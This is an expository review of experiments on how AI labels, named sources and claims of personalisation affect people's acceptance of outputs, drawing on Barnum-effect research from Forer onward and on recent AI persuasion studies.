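# Whether people accept AI-labelled outputs more readily than unlabelled ones

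## What is being compared when an output carries an AI label

An AI label is a notice, true or false, that an AI produced a text, a picture or a piece of advice. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act now require labels on some AI-generated content. Researchers have run many experiments on how people respond to these labels, partly to learn whether people accept an output more readily when they believe an AI made it.

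An experiment could show three randomly chosen groups the same sentence as a description of themselves: "You get on with most people, but there are worries you tell nobody about." The first group is told nothing about its source, the second is told that a psychologist wrote it, and the third is told that an AI did. Many readers in all three groups would probably call the sentence accurate, because it fits nearly everyone and people tend to rate such descriptions as good portraits of themselves (psychologists call this the Barnum effect). But the groups read the same words, so if their ratings differ by more than chance, what they were told about the author caused the difference.

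A researcher can compare the AI group with the group that saw no source, or with the group that saw the psychologist's name. The AI group can accept the output more readily than one of these groups but not the other.

### Three levels of acceptance

Accepting an output means treating it as true or worth following, and it can be measured at three levels. The easiest to measure is the reader's rating of the output's accuracy, quality or reliability. The second is a change in belief, which is harder to measure because the researcher has to know what the person thought beforehand. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, asked 1,601 Americans how strongly they supported a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after reading a message in its favour. Support rose by 9.74 points on average. The third level is action,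 such as taking the advice or paying for the product.

A high rating is weak evidence for the other two levels. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of experiments on persuasion by AI, treats shifts in belief, attitude and behaviour as direct evidence of persuasion and perceived message quality as a proxy. It also groups stated intentions with behaviour, which looks too generous given an experiment reported in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024). Reis, Reis and Kunde showed 1,230 people in the UK identical medical advice under the name of a physician, an AI chatbot, or a chatbot whose answers a physician had revised. Compared with the physician's name, the AI label lowered both the rated reliability of the advice and people's stated willingness to follow it. At the end, participants could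 save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the answers. Among those who had seen the physician's name, 19.3% saved it, compared with 18.5% of those who had seen the AI label, a difference well within chance. Judging by the ratings alone, one would have expected a gap. But saving a link is very different from following medical advice, so the result doesn't show that labels have no effect on behaviour.

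For beliefs that take the form of a number, researchers often use the weight of advice, which *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI assistance in pathology, credits to Harvey and Fischer. A person gives a first answer, sees some advice and then gives a final answer:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

If the first answer is 40, the advice is 60 and the final answer is 55, the weight is 15/20, or 0.75, so the person has moved three quarters of the way to the advice. A weight of 0 means no movement and 1 means full adoption. Someone who moves from 40 down to 35 after the same advice has a weight of −0.25. The measure is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, and *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when the two are close. For example, with a first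 answer of 58 and advice of 60, changing the final answer from 59 to 61 raises the weight from 0.5 to 1.5.

Averages of this measure also need a note saying who is included. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) reports an experiment in which investors could revise a pension portfolio after an AI recommendation. The mean weight was 0.51 among people who changed something, and 0.41 when the 77 who changed nothing were counted as zeros. Neither figure is evidence of the AI label's effect, because testing that would require giving other investors the same recommendation with a different label or none.

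The way an adviser is described probably affects how much people use the advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 people, found that people moved their judgements 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. The meta-analysis compares studies with different tasks, so these gaps are only a rough guide to how changing the description would affect people's response to the same piece of advice.

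### Named source and actual author

The named source is whoever or whatever the reader believes produced the output because of its label, and the actual author is whoever or whatever did produce it. An experimenter can vary the two separately by briefly misleading participants about where an output came from.

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, did this with advice to a friend whose relationship might be ending. People had written half of the 100 texts and GPT-4 the other half. Each participant saw five of them, all under the same label, and rated from 1 to 5 how satisfied they would be with the advice. The four combinations of author and label gave these means:

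| Actual author | Named source: human | Named source: AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.64 | 3.52 |
| Language model | 4.13 | 3.91 |

Each column of the table compares different texts under the same label. The model's texts scored higher than the human texts by 0.49 under the human label and by 0.39 under the AI label. Only the rows isolate the label's effect, because they compare the same texts under different labels. The AI label lowered ratings of the human texts by 0.12 and of the model's texts by 0.22, but these differences were not statistically significant. In a second experiment, which repeated the label on every page, the AI label lowered the average rating from 3.91 to 3.60, a statistically significant difference.

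If every label had been accurate, the experiment would have produced only two of the four cells, human texts labelled as human (3.64) and model texts labelled as AI (3.91). The AI texts would have scored 0.27 higher, which is the model's 0.49 advantage in writing minus the 0.22 penalty for its label. A reader could easily conclude from this that the AI label does no harm, or even helps. The two effects can also cancel out. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment on whether people felt heard, in which AI replies did better than human ones, but replies did worse when labelled as AI than when labelled as human. With accurate labels, the two kinds of reply did equally well.

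The same mixture is present in an experiment by Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. Their participants chose repeatedly between a deck of replies marked "HUMAN" and one marked "AI", and the marks were true. They picked the human deck more often and gave the AI replies higher ratings. The ratings could reflect better writing that overcame a penalty for the label, or no penalty at all, and nothing in the design can separate the two. (The researchers chose it on purpose, because people who seek comfort usually know whom or what they are asking.)

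A study that varies only the author is even less useful here, because participants see no label to react to. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), participants rated a computer's moral arguments as better than people's without knowing that a computer had written any of them, so the finding is about the quality of the arguments.

Nor can a researcher guess the reaction from the blind result. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, showed raters pairs of texts, one by a person and one by an AI, and asked which they preferred. For rephrased Wikipedia passages without labels, the human version won 48.8% of the choices, so the raters leaned very slightly towards the AI. With correct labels the human version won 64.8%. When the researchers swapped the labels, it won 31.6%. The blind test had given no hint of a swing that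 large. (Both labels were on the screen at once, which invites people to compare them, and a reader who sees a single label may react less.)

*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) recommends that researchers separate AI's effect on a text from the effect of disclosing AI. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, add that a study which changes only the label cannot show whether people respond differently to what an AI actually made. This limitation matters if the aim is to compare AI with people, but it matters little for a question about labels.

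### The label effect depends on the comparison

The label effect is the difference in acceptance that the label alone causes. In an experiment, it is the average acceptance of content with an AI label minus the average acceptance of the same content under another condition. The definition is incomplete until that other condition is specified.

In an invented example, the three groups rate the accuracy of the sentence about hidden worries out of 7. The average rating is 4.6 with no label, 4.8 with the AI label and 5.1 with a human expert's name. The AI label's rating is therefore 0.2 higher than the rating with no label and 0.3 lower than the rating with the expert's name. From these ratings, one researcher could report that people trust AI more and another that they trust it less, without either making an arithmetic error. The two results are consistent because the expert's name raises the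 rating by 0.5 over no label, which is 0.3 more than the AI label does.

In real data, the AI label sometimes scores between a human label and no label. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people a very short story by an AI system under a human name, under an AI's name or with no author line. The mean ratings out of 7 were 4.72 for the human name, 4.52 for the AI's name and 4.37 for no author line. The AI's name therefore scored 0.15 above no author line and 0.20 below the human name, though these differences were small enough to be chance. In the policy experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, the AI label scored 0.11 points above no label and 1.04 points below a human expert label on a 100-point scale, and neither difference was significant. The relationship study did not follow this order, because the model's texts scored 4.08 with no label and 3.91 with the AI label,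 which was below both alternatives.

The choice of comparison doesn't explain every disagreement between studies. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The medical experiment also compared AI with human labels, but its ratings favoured the human label. The tasks were very different, which probably matters a good deal. In *Algorithm appreciation*, the advice concerned numeric estimates and forecasts.

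### Unlabelled is not neutral

Most readers who see no label still form a view about who wrote the text, so the unlabelled group is not a neutral baseline. When Gallegos and colleagues asked participants who had seen no label, 39% thought a person had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Todasco and Cesare asked how long the author had spent on the story. The typical guess was 148 minutes under the human name and 6 under the AI's name. With no author line it was 75 minutes, about half the guess for the human but more than twelve times the guess for the AI, so those readers were picturing an author much more like a person than a machine.

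Readers' assumptions about who or what made an unlabelled output vary with the setting, the question and the content. In the moral-argument study, only seven participants (2.5%) guessed that some passages came from an AI, but they had to think of the possibility unprompted, whereas the policy study asked about it directly. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines marketplace reviews whose writers, with no researcher present, suspect that unlabelled books were written by AI. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports that people tend to credit the artworks they like to human artists, regardless of who or what made them, though its data cannot show whether liking a picture leads people to assume a human artist or assuming a human artist leads them to like it.

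How readers judge an unlabelled item can also depend on whether items near it are labelled. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) raises the possibility that labelling some items increases trust in false items without a label, because readers assume those are human work. Mitrevska and colleagues describe a similar finding from research on warnings about disputed content, known as the implied truth effect, in which items without a warning gain credibility when others carry one.

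If people respond to a guessed author much as they do to a named one, the AI label gave no new information to the 31% who already assumed an AI author, and the measured difference between labelled and unlabelled outputs comes mostly from everyone else. As more readers assume AI authorship by default, that difference should shrink even if nobody's opinion of AI changes.

In the invented ratings, the unlabelled version averaged 4.6. If its readers had simply been a mixture of people imagining a human expert and people imagining an AI, the average should have fallen between 4.8 and 5.1. Either they imagined someone less impressive than both, or having any author line raises the rating a little. Todasco and Cesare acknowledge this problem in their own data, since their unlabelled version omitted the author line instead of using a placeholder such as "Anonymous".

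### What would count as a yes

The same output without a label is the right comparison for asking whether people accept AI-labelled outputs more readily than unlabelled ones, though this baseline has faults. Gallegos and colleagues also consider it the most suitable baseline for judging a labelling law, because human work would stay unlabelled under most proposals. The answer is yes only if people accept the output more with an AI label than without one, by a margin that chance is unlikely to explain. Higher ratings would support a yes weakly, and larger changes in belief or behaviour would support it more strongly. If people accept an output more with an AI label than with a human name, that shows whom they prefer to hear from but doesn't answer the question.

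Failing to find a difference is evidence against one only if the study could have detected a difference large enough to matter. For the policy messages, the confidence interval for the effect of the AI label compared with no label ran from −1.73 to 1.96 points out of 100, which makes a gain of more than about two points unlikely. The short-story experiment could reliably detect only medium-sized effects, so it could easily have missed a small gain or loss from the AI label.

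## Why vague descriptions of a person are accepted as accurate

To know what an AI label adds to a description of someone, one must first know how readily people accept the description without the label. Psychologists have studied this since the 1940s using generic feedback, a description that passes for personal but would fit most people. Readers accept it so readily partly because of the statements themselves and partly because they believe someone produced the description by examining them in particular.

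### Forer's classroom experiment

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), Bertram Forer describes a night-club graphologist who took his clients' agreement as proof that his handwriting analysis was scientific. Forer replied that a psychologist could give a reading blindfolded and get as much agreement. He tested much the same idea on his introductory psychology class.

The 39 students filled in Forer's questionnaire about the hobbies, reading, job duties and secret hopes of their ideal person. A week later, each received a typed personality sketch with their own name on it. All the sketches consisted of the same 13 statements, which Forer had taken largely from an astrology book sold at newsstands. The class had a quiz that day, so he could seat the students two places apart without arousing suspicion, and nobody saw a neighbour's copy.

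After reading the sketch, the students rated from 0 to 5 how well the test revealed personality and how well the sketch revealed their own basic characteristics. The sketch's mean rating was 4.3, and 34 of the 39 students gave it a 4 or a 5. They then marked each of its 13 statements as true, false or uncertain, and on average marked 10.2 as true. When Forer asked who thought the test had done a good job, nearly every hand went up. When he read out the first statement and asked who had found something similar in their sketch, every hand went up and the class burst out laughing.

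Forer's study was a very good demonstration but a limited experiment, because it had no comparison group. His students took a test, then read widely applicable statements presented under their own names by a teacher whose authority they may have respected. Any of these factors could have raised the ratings. No one rated a genuine profile either, so we can't tell whether one would have scored lower than 4.3.

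Gonthier and Thomassin repeated the exercise with far more people in *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* (2024). The 2,269 psychology undergraduates, from five cohorts, took a brief fake test online before their first course on psychological measurement. Of these, 85% rated the test's effectiveness above the neutral point, and 77% were willing to use it as future psychologists. Because both figures concern the test, they are more comparable to Forer's students' ratings of his test, which 38 of the 39 put at 4 or 5, than to the 4.3 they gave the sketch. The scales and procedures differ too much to say whether students have become more sceptical since 1949, but a fake test can evidently still convince most of them.

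### What makes a statement easy to accept

Dickson and Kelly (1985), in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, a review of the research since Forer, describe several kinds of statement that go into such sketches. Forer's sketch contains examples of the main ones, given here in shortened form:

| Property | Example from Forer's sketch | Students who marked it true (of 39) |
|---|---|---|
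| High base rate | You tend to be critical of yourself | 38 |
| Double-headed | You are sometimes outgoing and sometimes reserved | 34 |
| Vague wording | You like a certain amount of change and variety | 37 |
| Favourable | You take pride in thinking independently | 34 |

The base rate of a statement is the share of people it is true of. Forer pointed out that nearly everyone has nearly every psychological trait to some degree, and that people differ in how much of each they have. Telling someone that they criticise themselves is therefore uninformative unless it includes whether they do so more than other people.

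A double-headed statement covers a trait and its opposite, so almost nothing readers remember about their own behaviour could contradict it. Vague wording lets each reader decide what it means, so a person who changes jobs every year and one who occasionally tries a new restaurant can both agree that they like "a certain amount" of variety. Many statements have several of these properties.

A simple calculation shows how far high base rates can go on their own. Suppose that each of 13 statements is true of 85% of people. The average reader will then find

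$$13 \times 0.85 = 11.05$$

statements that fit, or about 11. If the statements are independent of one another, roughly 88% of readers will find at least ten. To the reader this looks like a test that was right nearly every time. But the same sketch would have done as well, on average, for the person in the next seat, and the writer needed to know nothing about either of them. Even a reader who agreed with all 13 statements would share that result with about one person in eight.

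The role of flattery is less clear. Sundberg found in 1955 that the most widely accepted descriptions contained about five favourable statements for every unfavourable one, while the least accepted contained about two. This evidence was indirect because two judges had sorted the statements afterwards. Later researchers deliberately wrote favourable and unfavourable descriptions, and most found that people preferred the favourable ones. Dickson and Kelly know of one exception, a 1973 study by Dmitruk, Collins and Clinger, in which judges scored the participants' comments instead of participants giving a rating. When two later studies repeated the design with direct ratings, participants rated the favourable version higher.

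Rewriting a description to be less flattering usually makes it true of fewer people as well. Snyder and Shenkel raised this objection in 1976, and it means that people could prefer the favourable version because it is more accurate. Some evidence suggests that flattery also matters in its own right. Mosher found in 1965 that people with a strong need for approval were more accepting of favourable descriptions than others, and less accepting of unfavourable ones, which would be odd if people judged descriptions only on accuracy.

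Still, people can accept a sketch that contains little flattery. Forer's students most often accepted the statements about self-criticism and serious doubts about past decisions, each marked as true by 38 of the 39. Thirty-five agreed that they were worried and insecure beneath a controlled surface. Only 12 accepted the statement that some of their aspirations were unrealistic, the fewest for any statement. That statement is unflattering, but so are the others, which were widely accepted because almost everyone recognises themselves in them.

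### Whether readers are being fooled

Dickson and Kelly argue that people accept many vague statements about themselves because the statements fit and there is nothing to compare them with. They disagree with Forer, who subtitled his paper "A Classroom Demonstration of Gullibility" and concluded that he had fooled his students. Most people would reject a claim that they had one brown eye and one grey. Dickson and Kelly also cite Dana and Fouke (1979), who found that people can often easily tell true feedback from false when it is specific.

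The two sides are partly talking about different judgements. A student who agrees that they are sometimes self-critical has made no mistake. Forer's main complaint was about the next step, from "these statements fit me" to "this test works", and his data give it some support. Students who marked more statements as true gave the sketch higher ratings, but their ratings of the test had no significant relationship to the number of statements they accepted. One student accepted only 5 of the 13 statements, rated the sketch at 2 and still gave the test a 4. (With nearly all the test ratings at 4 or 5, there was admittedly little variation in which a relationship could show up.)

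The truth of the statements only partly explains why people accept them. Marks and Kammann reported in 1980 that students accepted even specific, inaccurate feedback as descriptive of themselves, although the students did not rate it very highly. Marks and Kammann attributed much of the effect to suggestion. So readers respond to accuracy, but they seem inclined to agree from the start.

A better test of gullibility is whether readers realise that a description would fit other people. In 1977 Greene asked students whether a description was accurate and whether it described them as a unique person. They rated it as accurate but not unique to them, and recognised that it could apply equally well to their classmates. In 1984 Harris and Greene compared three kinds of feedback: a generic sketch, a genuine profile from a standard personality questionnaire, and a profile with the student's scores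 reversed. The students rated the generic sketch as more accurate and less individual than either of the others.

The generic sketch received higher accuracy ratings than the genuine profile, which is a problem for anyone who uses such ratings to judge a test. This result would be expected if the genuine profile made more claims that could be wrong, since some of them would be wrong for some people.

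But Greene had prompted his students to think about uniqueness by asking about it. Other researchers, beginning with Ziv and Nevenhaus in 1972, had people rate how well "their" description fit them and how well it fit people in general. In four such studies, participants thought the description truer of themselves, which suggests that they had overlooked how widely it applied. Dickson and Kelly suggest that people can separate accuracy from uniqueness when asked to, but may not do so otherwise. This fits most of the evidence. It also means that studies that ask only about accuracy, as most do, cannot show whether a reader has noticed that the text is generic.

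*Science versus the stars* (2008) reports an experiment in which 52 college students tried to pick out their own description from a pair, one real and one bogus. They chose the real one more often than chance would predict when the descriptions came from the NEO Five-Factor Inventory, a personality questionnaire, but not when they came from computer-generated astrological charts. Yet the students' accuracy ratings showed a Barnum effect for both methods. Their choices therefore revealed a difference between the methods that ratings alone would have largely missed.

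People are not especially good at recognising their own personality profiles. Greene, Harris and Macon (1979) asked students to choose between their real questionnaire profile and its inverse. Seniors and graduate students reliably chose the real one. Sophomores did not in the first experiment, which included only 17 of them, but did in a second. They also recognised their intellectual strengths and weaknesses more reliably than their personal characteristics. It seems that most people can be sure a personality description belongs to someone else only when it is quite wrong.

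### The claim that the description was made for the reader

Forer's students had taken a test and saw their own names on the page, so they had good reason to think the sketch was about them. To test the effect of this belief, Snyder and Larson gave students a general description in 1972, telling one group that it came from an analysis of them specifically and another that it was generally true of people. The first group rated it as a more accurate description of their personalities.

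Dickson and Kelly list six later publications with the same result. Snyder was an author on four of them, which is a reason for some caution, but Jackson (1978) and Baillargeon and Danis (1984) found the result independently.

Two studies found no significant difference. In Collins, Dmitruk and Ranney (1977), the ratings still leaned towards the "for you" version. Hinrichsen and Bradley (1974) gave four groups of students four different tests, and the ratings leaned the same way for three tests and the opposite way for the fourth. The researchers had matched the students on their faith in psychological tests, which might explain the different result, though Dickson and Kelly complain that the paper did not make clear how the matching worked. It seems more likely that modest studies sometimes miss the effect than that there is no effect. The size of the effect is unclear because Dickson and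 Kelly report only its direction and significance.

The comparison group in these experiments was not a neutral baseline either, because the words "generally true of people" warned readers that the text was generic. The gap between the two groups could therefore exist because the personal claim raised acceptance, because the warning lowered it, or both. Separating these effects would require a third group that was told nothing about whom the description was for.

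In *Why Horoscopes Are True* (1974), Snyder asked people for different amounts of birth information and then gave them all the same horoscope. Those asked for more precise details rated the horoscope as more accurate, even though he hadn't used the details. Apparently, being asked for them was enough to make the horoscope seem personal.

Handing over more information doesn't always make people more likely to believe the result. Merrens and Richards (1973) gave three groups personality questionnaires of different lengths, and the shortest one received the best ratings for accuracy and depth. This may be because an exact birth date seems to single a person out, while fifty extra questions mostly seem tedious.

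### Personalisation by AI systems

In the experiments with "for you" descriptions, the claim of personalisation was false and the text stayed the same. In recent experiments with AI systems, the system usually does adapt its output to the user, and the researchers check whether the user notices. These experiments also show whether people who find an output more personal accept it more.

In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 Americans with some investing experience to rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI and then rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned it in advance. For only half of the participants, it tied its arguments to their circumstances and values, mentioning details such as their work, age or income. The recommendation, the evidence and the order of the arguments followed the same plan for both groups.

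Participants rated the tailored advice 5.57 and the untailored advice 3.39 on a 7-point index of how far it drew on their personal situation. After tailored arguments, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% after untailored ones, and they also moved further towards the AI's ranking. But they did not rate the AI as detectably more correct, intelligent, likeable or trustworthy. A study like Forer's, which relies on ratings, would have missed the effect on rankings.

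The effect varied across measures of behaviour, though. Participants also rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to invest in each stock. These ratings shifted in favour of the AI's top choice over its bottom choice by an average of 27.6 points with tailored arguments and 27.4 without. Tailoring seems to have led people to reorder their lists without making them much keener on the AI's top choice.

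In the same experiment, Rahman and colleagues separately varied whether the AI adapted its speaking style to the participant's personality. Participants noticed this too, but less strongly, and it had no reliable effect on their rankings after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. Feeling that an AI talks like them may therefore matter less to people than hearing it connect its advice to their lives.

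*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a larger trial by Google DeepMind, found much less. It analysed 992 people who had discussed relationships with a language model on five consecutive days. One group's model had summaries of their earlier conversations, another's had a summary of a long survey they had completed, and a control group's model had no personal information. Both kinds of personalisation strengthened people's feeling that the model knew them, with substantial differences from the control group of 0.67 and 0.79 standard deviations.

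After the last session, participants judged the model's suggestions for unusual uses of a household item, some of which were impossible. Those with personalised models accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the control group. People whose model remembered earlier conversations accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, but Akbulut and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory. After the first day, participants with personalised models reported being less inclined to take the advice than the control group, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations.

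The researchers suggest that a model that seems to know too much too soon may put people off. This could explain the survey group's result, but it fits the memory group badly, because on the first day that group's model had only its instructions to personalise and no earlier conversations to draw on. Something in those instructions may have made the model's advice less appealing regardless of what information it had about the person, and the researchers acknowledge that this could account for the difference.

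Two other studies also give reasons to distinguish a feeling of personalisation from acceptance. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports an experiment in which personalised, AI-written letters about climate change increased American parents' empathic engagement but had no consistent effect on their behaviour. In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026), people who received a higher share of messages matched to their personality viewed the messages more favourably overall, but matching had no detectable effect on their ratings of individual messages. A reader's sense that an AI writes for them may build up over many messages, in which case an experiment with a single text could understate it.

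None of these experiments isolates the effect of claiming that a text is personalised. When an AI ties its argument to someone's job, the argument itself changes and may suit that person better. To isolate the claim's effect, some participants would have to read a generic text that they falsely believed an AI had tailored to them, much as Snyder's participants read generic horoscopes that they believed were personal.

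### Separating the claim from the AI label

An AI label on a personality description often implies that the description is personalised. A notice such as "our model analysed your answers to create this profile" states both that an AI produced the text and that the text is about the reader. If people accept the profile more readily with this notice than without it, either claim could be the reason.

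Researchers can create the same problem for good reasons. In *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026), an experiment on AI writing suggestions, one group learned that the AI would work only from the passages they had highlighted, and the other learned that it would use the full texts whatever they highlighted. Both instructions were accurate, which helped participants understand the system, but the groups therefore differed both in the personalisation they received and in what they believed about it.

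To separate the two in the case of generic feedback, a researcher needs four groups who read exactly the same description. In this invented example, they rate its accuracy out of 7:

| | No mention of AI | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| No claim of personalisation | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| "Based on your answers" | 4.7 | 4.5 |

The AI label lowered the rating by 0.2 in both rows, and the claim of personalisation raised it by 0.5. A company that compared only its full notice (4.5) with no notice (4.2) would find a gain of 0.3 and might mistake it for customers' trust in AI.

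Participants will not separate the two ideas as neatly as the table does. Someone who reads "an AI wrote this description of you" may well assume that the AI had some information about them, even if the notice doesn't mention any. The researcher should therefore ask every group how much they thought the description was based on them. If the AI label alone raises that belief, some of its effect on acceptance may come from readers assuming the text is personal. That part of the effect would disappear for an output that nobody expects to be about them, such as a news story.

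## Experts, students and computers as the named source of generic feedback

Decades before language models existed, psychologists tested whether people accept generic feedback more readily from some sources than from others. Participants usually took a personality test and later read a description supposedly based on their answers. Researchers might attribute the description to a psychologist, a student, an astrologer or a computer. Since all the participants believed the description was personal, any difference in acceptance had to come from its supposed source.

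None of these experiments included a group that read a personal description without being told who or what had prepared it. The results are therefore direct evidence on whether people accept a description more readily when it is attributed to a computer rather than a person, but only indirect evidence on whether they accept it more readily than one with no named source.

### Psychologists, students and astrologers

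In 1963 Ulrich and colleagues had inexperienced students each give a friend two personality tests, explain that they were studying personality, and later return a generic sketch. According to Dickson and Kelly, the 79 sketches received a mean accuracy rating of 4.05, and three quarters of the ratings were good or excellent. In an earlier experiment, 57 people who got their sketch from a psychologist had given a mean rating of 4.38. Ulrich and colleagues concluded that people accept an interpretation from a beginner as readily as one from a professional.

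The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The two groups took part in different experiments, so they may have differed in more than the source. The beginners were also friends of the people they assessed, and people may assume a friend knows them well or hesitate to contradict one. The means also differ by a third of a point in the psychologist's favour.

Snyder and Larson made a similar comparison within one experiment in 1972. The named source of the feedback was a clinical psychologist for 20 people and a graduate student for another 20, and both groups rated the feedback 4.6 on average. If the scale ended at 5, as Forer's did, there was little room for a more prestigious source to raise the ratings.

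Danis (1980), in *L'effet Barnum*, a master's thesis from Quebec, also criticises the early experiments for not checking whether participants actually thought more highly of the psychologist. Rosen (1975) did check, by asking people how well a psychologist could describe someone's personality from test results, and how well an astrologer could do so from the birth dates of the person and their parents. They had significantly more faith in the psychologist. Yet they accepted a generic description equally from both, after Rosen adjusted for how true the statements were of people in general. This is better evidence than a comparison of job titles alone, because the participants were shown to hold different opinions of the two sources.

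In *Experimenter Prestige and Feedback Related to Acceptance of Genuine Personality Interpretations*, Bradley and Bradley (1977) also found no effect of prestige on people's acceptance of real test results. But Danis reports that the Bradleys' 64 participants did not rate the psychologist as significantly more competent or trustworthy than the student. The experiment may therefore have failed to create a difference in prestige.

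The method of assessment also seems to matter little. In *Acceptance of general personality interpretations prior to and after receipt*, Snyder, Larsen and Bloom (1976) told people that a description came from a psychological test, their handwriting or astrology. All three groups accepted it equally, and more than people who heard that it was "generally true of people", so being assessed apparently mattered more than the method. In 1977, Collins and colleagues tried a satirical personality test. The 13 people who took it gave their descriptions a mean rating of 3.84, against 4.06 from 16 people who took a valid test, a difference well within chance.

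The supposed method of assessment may have some influence. In a 1974 experiment, Snyder found that people gave the same description a mean rating of 4.54 when it supposedly came from a projective test, 4.36 when it came from an interview and 4.22 when it came from an objective questionnaire. (In a projective test, such as the Rorschach, people respond to inkblots or other ambiguous material.) The differences were statistically significant. Richards and Merrens found the same order among 74 people in 1971, but their differences were not significant. In their study, 90% rated the description as good or excellent after the Rorschach, 80% after an interview and 74% after a questionnaire. Dickson and Kelly call this a weak trend, which seems right. People may more readily believe that a test offers hidden insight when they can't follow how it works, but none of these results establishes that explanation.

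Lattal and Lattal (1967) tried to change people's opinion of a single test. The 24 people in the "valid" condition gave a mean of 4.29, and the 27 in the "invalid" condition gave 3.55. The difference of 0.74 was not statistically significant, and the researchers didn't check whether the two groups actually viewed the test differently. The result is compatible with no effect or with quite a large one.

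### Unflattering descriptions

The main exception concerns unfavourable descriptions. In 1976 Halperin and colleagues varied the assessor's status and how favourable the description was. The high-status assessor had a doctorate in clinical psychology, directed a mental health centre and edited a journal. The middle-status assessor had a master's degree and a year's experience in a mental health centre, and the low-status assessor was an undergraduate with about as much experience as a mental health technician.

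Dmitruk and colleagues had written the descriptions a few years earlier, in matched favourable and unfavourable versions. In the favourable version, for instance, the reader has minor weaknesses and can usually make up for them, while in the unfavourable version the weaknesses are major and hard to make up for.

Participants accepted the favourable description equally from all three assessors, but accepted the unfavourable one less when it came from the undergraduate. The assessor with a doctorate had no detectable advantage over the one with a master's degree, so participants seem to have doubted someone who appeared unqualified more than they deferred to eminence.

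This makes sense if people consider the source of a description mainly when they dislike what it says. They will then probably look for a reason to reject it, and an assessor's limited training gives them one. Another explanation is that favourable descriptions already score near the top of the scale, so the source can't raise their scores much.

The evidence for the exception is thin. Dmitruk and colleagues varied status and favourability together in their 1973 experiment with judges and found no effect of status, though nobody checked whether participants had noticed the difference. Danis, writing in 1980, knew of no attempt to repeat Halperin's experiment. Dickson and Kelly still list the exception among conclusions they hold "with some confidence", but they describe no other experiment that found it.

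### How accepted feedback raises faith in its source

Accepting a description also leads people to think better of whoever produced it. Snyder and colleagues measured participants' faith in psychological testing, handwriting analysis and astrology before and after they read a generic description. Faith in all three rose, and so did participants' opinion of the diagnostician's skill. Dickson and Kelly name four other studies in which faith in both the method and the interpreter increased after feedback.

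These readers seem to have made the inference that Forer complained about, from "these statements fit me" to "this test works". In a 1974 experiment by Hinrichsen and Bradley, people thought better of personality tests after receiving a generic profile, whether they had started with a low or a high opinion of them.

Generic feedback can also change how people see themselves. Delaney and Woodyard reported in 1974 that people whose astrological profile described them as dominant and fond of change later rated themselves higher on these traits than people whose profile described the opposite. Everyone had an astrological profile, so the study does not show whether the astrologer's name helped. Bradley and Bradley found no change in self-attitudes after genuine feedback, so the result may depend on how directly the later questions repeat the description.

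Correlations between trust and acceptance are hard to interpret. If people who call a computer's description accurate also say they trust computers, their trust could have led them to accept the description, or reading it could have led them to trust computers. Asking about trust before people read the description rules out the second possibility, but a correlation could still arise if some people give high ratings to everything.

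### The fear of an aura of accuracy

Psychologists had practical reasons to ask whether people would be less critical of feedback when a computer was named as its source. Moreland (1991), in *Assessment of Validity in Computer-Based Test Interpretations*, traces the first computer-written interpretations to the Mayo Clinic in the late 1950s. Patients there marked their answers to a long personality questionnaire on special cards. A computer scored the cards and printed descriptions from a library of 62 statements. In 1965 a service set up by Roche Laboratories began selling more elaborate reports by post, and about a quarter of eligible American psychiatrists and psychologists used it over the next 17 years.

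Computer-generated test reports were largely written by people. In most commercial systems, a psychologist wrote the statements and the rules that matched them to test scores, drawing partly on research and partly on experience, and the computer applied the rules. Only two of the systems on sale when Moreland wrote chose their statements entirely by measured associations between scores and people's characteristics.

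By the 1980s these products had multiplied faster than the research on them. Matarazzo argued in *Science* in 1983 that only qualified users should have them until research showed that their validity didn't depend on the user's training. A year later, Lanyon complained that systems without demonstrated validity had become the norm and that the professionals who bought them generally couldn't tell good ones from bad. In such a market, a belief that computers are accurate would be harmful, since it would lead people to trust poor reports just because a computer produced them.

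In 1972, O'Dell gave 145 participants a genuine interpretation of their answers to a personality questionnaire and one or two generic ones, all as computer printouts. Participants rated the generic descriptions as more accurate than the genuine ones. Because every description was a printout, the experiment cannot show whether coming from a computer made any of them more believable.

### Experiments with a computer as the named source

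Snyder and Larson's 1972 experiment also included the first direct test of a computer source against a human one. Participants heard that either a computer or a human experimenter had prepared their interpretation, and received it as a printout or in handwriting to match. Acceptance didn't differ significantly, although participants were slightly inclined to rate the computer's version as more accurate. They never saw a computer, so only the label and the look of the page indicated the source.

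In 1975, Orpen and Jamotte told 29 people that a computer had analysed their test, 29 that a psychologist had, and 29 that a fellow student had. Dickson and Kelly give the mean acceptance as 3.48 for both the computer and the psychologist and 2.37 for the fellow student, and describe the differences as non-significant.

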